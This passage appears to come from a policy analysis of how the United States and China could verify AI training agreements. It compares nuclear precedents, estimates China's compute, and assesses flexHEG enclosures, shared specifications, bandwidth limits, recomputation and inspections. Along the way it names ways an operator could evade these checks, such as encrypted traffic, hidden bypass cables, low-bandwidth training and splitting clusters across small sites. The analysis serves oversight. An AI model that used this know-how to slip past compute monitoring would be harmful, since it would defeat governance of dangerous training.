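The 6502's main limitation is speed. It runs at roughly a million clock cycles a second, which is enough to count gamma rays and compare the totals with a few limits, but too slow to follow the traffic inside an AI cluster. A similar chip might compare a few summary figures, such as a reported operation count, with agreed thresholds. But a much faster device would have to produce those figures, and that device would need to be trusted too.

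### When the exchange itself looks like espionage

From the mid-1990s, scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia met with Chinese counterparts, including some from the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons. They discussed how to verify arms control agreements and secure nuclear material. In 1998 they jointly demonstrated equipment for guarding and accounting for such material at an institute near Beijing.

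The exchanges collapsed the following year. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, which China denied, and the committee's report treated scientific visits as opportunities for espionage. The equipment demonstrated in Beijing was not a warhead design, but suspicion of the laboratories themselves was enough to make it politically difficult for them to keep working with the Chinese.

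This is probably the closest precedent for American and Chinese chip engineers, and it shows that an accusation against members could end a joint project even if the technology is carefully designed. An open project would leave less to steal, but its members might also work on secret or commercially valuable chips and be accused over that work.

### Locks for other countries' weapons

The nuclear device most like a kill switch is a Permissive Action Link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from detonating a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues report that the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union did not have to put American hardware in its warheads. Both countries wanted to prevent an unauthorised launch, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

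After the attacks of September 2001, the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons, and American officials considered offering locks for them. Press reports in 2007 said Pakistanis suspected that any American technology in their warheads might include a secret kill switch. These reports are second-hand evidence about a secret programme, so they can't establish how much this fear affected Pakistan's decisions. But the fear would have been reasonable, because Pakistan might have discovered a kill switch only when a weapon failed, and the owner of a chip could face the same problem.

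The contrast between the two cases suggests that a rival will accept an idea for a sensitive device more readily than the device itself. If the design for a root of trust were published openly, China could adopt it without accepting the American chip.

### How AI chips compare

The nuclear cases differ from the case of AI chips in whether the verification device was separate from the controlled product, how many devices the countries needed, and what the supplier stood to gain by denying access.

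| Case | Separate from the controlled product? | Devices needed | Did the supplier gain from denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic project, 1986 | Yes, far from the bombs | Three stations per country | The scientists did not, but opponents of a test ban did |
| Joint Verification Experiment | Yes, in a hole beside the bomb | Equipment for two explosions | No, Washington wanted Moscow to accept its method |
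| Information barrier | Yes, outside the warhead's container | A few per inspection site | Neither side, if both wanted the inspection |
| American locks for Pakistan | No, inside the warhead | One or more per warhead | Possibly, if it wanted to disable the weapons |
| On-chip verification | No, inside the accelerator | One per chip | Yes, denying China powerful chips is American policy |

The nuclear projects were possible because the measuring equipment was separate from the weapons. The Soviet Union could receive a seismograph without receiving an American bomb. The seismograph was still subject to export controls, but the licensing decision concerned only the measuring equipment, and NRDC could get a licence in days. With on-chip verification, sending China the device means sending it the accelerator. A separate verification device for AI data centres would be closer to the seismic model.

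The nuclear teams had few enough devices to give each one individual attention. A Soviet officer could seal the instruments at three stations, and an airlift could supply two explosions. The 30,000-chip training run in the earlier example would need 30,000 working roots of trust. Even with one separate device for each eight-chip server, it would need 3,750 devices, too many to guard and examine individually.

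The supplier's interests are harder to change through engineering. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to use CORRTEX, so it flew the equipment there and let Soviet scientists watch it work. In the seismic project, by contrast, the American officials who judged whether a test ban was verifiable often opposed the ban, and van der Vink and Paine blame this conflict of interest for much of the delay. A similar conflict could arise with AI chips, because the Bureau of Industry and Security would decide whether China could receive a controlled verification device while also working to keep advanced computing technology out of China.

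## What could the two countries build together while the controls remain?

A verification feature on newly exported American chips would apply to only a small part of the AI computing power in China. Public estimates measure that power in H100-equivalents, meaning each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, covers older legal imports and Chinese-made chips. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, covers smuggled chips, which it estimates from indictments and press investigations.

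Neither covers the H200s that arrived this year. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that several large internet companies have about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, they have about 50,000 in total. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100.

| Chips in China | H100-equivalents | Range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Nvidia and AMD chips, legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 22% |
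| Licensed H200s | 50,000 | 30,000–100,000 | 2% |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1,600,000 | 32% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 44% |
| Total | about 2,070,000 | | 100% |

The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, except for the H200s, whose range runs from three companies to all ten that the US government has approved. ChinaTalk's own figure for smuggled chips is lower, at 452,000, partly because it assumes fewer were Blackwells. Using that figure would raise the Chinese-made share to 48%.

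Apart from the H200s, the figures run only to about the end of 2025. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Another year of deliveries at that rate would add about 600,000 H100-equivalents, if the processors perform like the average chip in ChinaTalk's list. Chinese-made chips would then make up more than half of the total, unless smuggling had also grown a lot.

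Now suppose that every American chip licensed from today carried a verification feature. If *N* is the computing power of those new chips and *B* is what China already has, the feature reaches a share of

*c* = *N* / (*N* + *B*).

If Beijing let in another 50,000 H200s, the feature would cover about 2% of the computing power in China (range 1.5% to 4%). Letting in 600,000, the number reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, would raise the share to 22% (range 15% to 32%). These ranges set every row of the table to its highest or lowest value, so they are wider than 90% intervals. The chips in Hong Kong have already been made, so the feature could be added to them only through firmware. For the feature to cover half of China's computing power, Chinese companies would have to import about two million new H200s, and Nvidia has stopped shipping them.

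CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are weak enough to export under the American rules. If each card matched an H20, the order would add as much computing power as about 450,000 H100s. A feature required only on chips above the export thresholds would not be required on any of these cards.

The feature could reach far more of the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk estimates this rented computing at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its separate estimate, based on the work that Chinese AI models have to do, gave the same total of about 2.8 million for chips at home and abroad. ChinaTalk acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

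An agreement on training runs would therefore need evidence from Huawei's chips, and from Nvidia chips that left the factory years ago.

### How would a flexHEG device work?

FlexHEG is meant to work with any company's accelerator. In Petrie and colleagues' design, a secure enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory, and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can also observe part of the AI chip's internal state. One enclosure could hold several AI chips.

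If a Chinese company trained a model on 30,000 accelerators in such enclosures, the check might go like this:

1. Code and data arrive at an enclosure. The guarantee processor records them and passes them to the AI chip.
2. As the chip works, the guarantee processor keeps a tally of its operations for that training run.
3. The guarantee processors in different enclosures exchange signed messages and add up their tallies without counting any work twice.
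4. They issue a single signed statement that the model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The American inspector would learn that the run was under the limit, but not the exact number or anything about the model. If somebody tried to open an enclosure, its sensors could erase the signing key and blow fuses that ruin the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep these sensors separate from the guarantee processor so nobody could set them off remotely.

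Sending everything through one processor might slow the AI chip down, but Ansari found no published work on how much. The processor is also a single point of failure, although engineers can concentrate their defences there.

Estimates of when flexHEG could be ready depend on the version. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would help with the older Nvidia chips in China. But Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security, and think strong physical protection could take several years.

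### Three routes to a design both sides trust

Aarne and Petrie discuss three ways to get a flexHEG design that rival countries would accept. The quickest is to examine an existing design and modify it where necessary. This works better for firmware and processor logic than for the enclosure. Open projects such as OpenTitan have small budgets, but governments or philanthropists could easily increase them.

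Commercial designs are a riskier starting point. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside some of its processors, was meant to protect data even from the computer's owner. Ansari recounts how researchers repeatedly broke it with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. These attacks exploited mistakes rather than planted backdoors, but a hostile state could use either.

The countries could instead design the device together from the beginning, so that each side could reject any part whose purpose was unclear. Aarne and Petrie think this may be most necessary for the enclosure. But the enclosure is also the part the designers would most want to keep secret, and secrecy could bring it under American export rules.

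If the two sides can't work together that closely, they could fall back on the paired processors described earlier, one from each bloc, which lock the device if their outputs differ. Each side would need to trust only its own processor. Other countries could trust the pair as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that duplicate parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the price of the AI chip. These percentages are illustrative, and nobody has priced a real device. The extra 5% would add $1,500 to the price of a $30,000 accelerator, or $45 million to a cluster of 30,000 of them. That is a lot of money for a laboratory, but not for a company that can afford the cluster.

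Both sides would still have to trust the mechanism that compares the two outputs and the enclosure that protects it. If the enclosure weren't secure, somebody could open it and connect the AI chip directly to the network, bypassing both processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one.

A device that only reports could be simpler because nothing inside the box would need to compare the two processors' reports. Each processor could sign its own report, and the inspector could accept a claim only if the reports matched. But both processors would still have to see all the traffic, so the enclosure would matter just as much.

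### What needs no exchange of advanced chips?

#### A common specification

The United States and China could publish a joint specification for verification features, and each could build them into its own chips. The specification would set the format of an attestation and the rules for counting operations. A landmark server could then query an Ascend chip in the same way as an Nvidia chip. The two countries would only have to exchange documents, and American export rules generally don't restrict published documents.

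The specification would need to describe the security hardware separately from the rest of the chip, so that any manufacturer could copy it. It should also allow for new cryptography. Ansari notes that if an algorithm built into a chip's circuits becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

A common format would not ensure that the chips report accurately, because each side's inspectors would still depend on the other side's chip designer to follow the specification and keep no spare keys. The specification would also not cover the two million H100-equivalents already in China unless their makers could add the features through firmware.

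#### Monitors on the network

Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange data, so inspectors could watch or limit the connections between them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for international AI agreements and find that four include devices outside the chip. They think such devices might check chips without security features of their own, but say it is an open question whether this would always work.

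*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could exchange data freely within their group and run models for users, but the limit would make it hard to combine groups for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code. A cluster of 30,000 chips would need 235 limiters, one per group, compared with 3,750 if every eight-chip server had one.

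Suppose the 128 chips produce 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second for users. At four bytes per token, that takes 3.2 megabits a second, so inspectors set a limit of 10 megabits a second. To train a model with 100 billion parameters, each group of chips would regularly have to send updates to the others. At two bytes per parameter, one full update is 200 gigabytes and would take 44 hours to send under the limit. Ordinary training sends updates every few seconds, so the limit would make it far too slow.

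But researchers have found ways to train with far less communication. Ansari cites work that cuts the necessary bandwidth by a factor of 100, which would shorten the 44 hours to 27 minutes, or to 83 minutes if inspectors lowered the limit to the 3.2 megabits that users need. INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered computers, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Companies have so far used these methods for models of up to about 10 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the best ones. A bandwidth limit would still slow a secret training run, but inspectors couldn't rely on it alone.

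A monitor that only watches has other weaknesses. Petrie and colleagues report that Amazon is developing network cards to encrypt all traffic between its servers. A monitor could then record how much data passed and when, but not what it contained. Classifiers that infer the workload from this information remain unproven against an operator who tries to fool them. Inspectors would also have to make sure no hidden cable bypassed the monitor.

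#### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors could check a company's account of what it ran in a data centre by repeating some of the computation. During training, the company would regularly save a snapshot of the model and record a fingerprint of each snapshot with the inspectors. Later, the inspectors would pick a few intervals between snapshots at random. They would load the snapshot from the start of each interval, repeat the computation and check whether the result matched the snapshot from the end.

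This would take little computing. A training run at the 10²⁶ threshold needs about 2.9 million chip-days. If the company divided it into 10,000 intervals, each would take 290 chip-days to repeat. If 5% of the intervals were false, repeating 60 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval, by the same arithmetic as for sampled chips. That would take 17,400 chip-days, or about 17 days on 1,000 chips.

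The inspectors' chips would have to be similar to the company's. Different accelerators round numbers and add them up in slightly different ways, so an Nvidia chip may not reproduce an Ascend's results exactly. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a cheating company might then hide something within that tolerance.

Repeating the declared work shows that it was real. Inspectors would also need to know that the data centre did nothing else, so they would add up the remaining time. A data centre with 40,000 chips has 4 million chip-days over 100 days. If inspectors can account for 3.5 million, the remaining 500,000 are far too few for a run at the threshold. But six such data centres would have 3 million chip-days unaccounted for, which is enough. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the gaps across the whole country and any chips it rents abroad.

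The hardest part is finding somewhere to repeat the work. The snapshots contain the model itself, so the company must trust the site not to leak them. Inspectors must also trust the site's chips to compute correctly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a data centre that both sides trust "a tall order". American rules would keep the newest chips out of a data centre in China, and Chinese law might prevent companies from sending their models to one elsewhere.

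#### Inspectors in the building

Physical inspection needs the least new technology. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that no declared chip leaves the site, whoever made the chips. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors. If monitoring failed, the operator could cut power to the whole building while inspectors watched. This works equally well for Huawei's Ascend chips and Nvidia's H100s.

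But inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Satellites would detect a single cluster of 30,000 chips but might miss the same chips split evenly among six sites, and better methods of distributed training would make it easier to use those sites together. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an agreement, as the computing needed for a dangerous model falls.

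Smuggled chips make this problem worse in China, because their owners already have reasons to hide them. Newly smuggled chips might carry a verification feature, but nobody would declare them. Trade records can give some clues. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The difference suggests large-scale smuggling, though it doesn't show where the servers went.

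#### Trials on chips each side already owns

Researchers could test many of these ideas without exporting any chips. Chinese companies bought about 116,000 H800s before the United States banned their sale to China in October 2023. The H800 does as much arithmetic as the H100 but has slower links to other chips. An American laboratory could publish a method for repeating a training interval and try it on H100s, while a Chinese company tried it on its own H800s. They could publish their results and see how closely their snapshots matched. The same teams could test bandwidth limits, and Chinese researchers could repeat the trial on Ascend chips.

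A shared laboratory in a third country would let the teams work side by side. Singapore would be convenient, but since November, advanced chips sent there have generally needed an American licence. Older or weaker chips below the export thresholds would be easier to send and good enough to test a network monitor. They would be less useful for testing an enclosure, which has to fit a modern chip and handle its heat.

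### How do the options compare?

The table uses Ansari's feasibility ratings where Ansari gives one. A "currently deployable" mechanism already exists at least as a working prototype. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

| Option | What it can verify | Readiness | What crosses a border | Export rules | What each side must trust |
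|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Operations, location, details of a training run | Requires R&D | Designs, sample devices, inspectors | Controls on unpublished designs and on devices | The enclosure and the factory |
| Common specification | Identity, location, later operations | Near-term on existing security hardware; requires R&D against a state | Documents | Mostly free if published | The other side's chip designer |
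| Network limits | That groups of chips are not training together | Near-term | Monitors or their designs, inspectors | Depend on the device and its encryption | That no cable bypasses the monitor |
| Repeated computations | That declared work was real | Requires R&D | Snapshots and code | Chip licences for the site; Chinese data law | The site and its chips |
| Physical inspection | Number and place of declared chips | Currently deployable | Inspectors | Apply to designs that inspectors might learn | That the list of sites is complete |
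| Trials on owned chips | Whether a method works | Not rated | Published methods and results | Mostly free if published | The other team's measurements |

The mechanisms that could be used sooner would verify less. Inspectors could start counting chips almost immediately, but they wouldn't know what the chips were computing. With FlexHEG, they could learn much more, but it would take years to be ready. A rudimentary location check has already worked on an H100, so a common specification might begin with location and add operation counts once the hardware is secure enough.

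### Would the mechanisms arrive too late?

Ansari warns that the chance to build verification into chips may not last. A handful of companies make the world's advanced chips, so a few governments can decide what goes into them. If Chinese factories can meet Chinese demand, Washington will no longer be able to insist on a feature in return for access. If on-chip mechanisms take the estimated five and a half to eight years from now, they will be ready between mid-2032 and late 2034.

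China is unlikely to catch up in AI chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, but this forecast ends before the verification features would be widespread. The controls may also help China catch up sooner. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls push a rival to develop its own chips faster, while very loose ones let it evade them.

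Washington might still offer better chips in exchange for verification. In November Trump suggested that China could be allowed to buy Blackwells in two or three years, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A verification feature good enough for a treaty would probably not be ready by then, so Washington would have released the chips before it could trade them for verification. Beijing also already turns away most of the H200s that Washington would let it buy, so it isn't clear how much it would concede for better chips.

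This objection is strongest against features that only American companies can supply. Network monitors, inspections and a common specification would work just as well if China stopped buying American chips altogether. A network monitor works regardless of who made the chips behind it, and an inspector can count Huawei's Ascends as easily as Nvidia's H100s. A common specification would even become more useful as Huawei's market share grew, provided that Huawei adopted it.

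They would lose some help with the inventory, though. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on the narrow supply chain to track new chips: TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also have to count chips at every new factory in China, which they could enter only with Beijing's consent.
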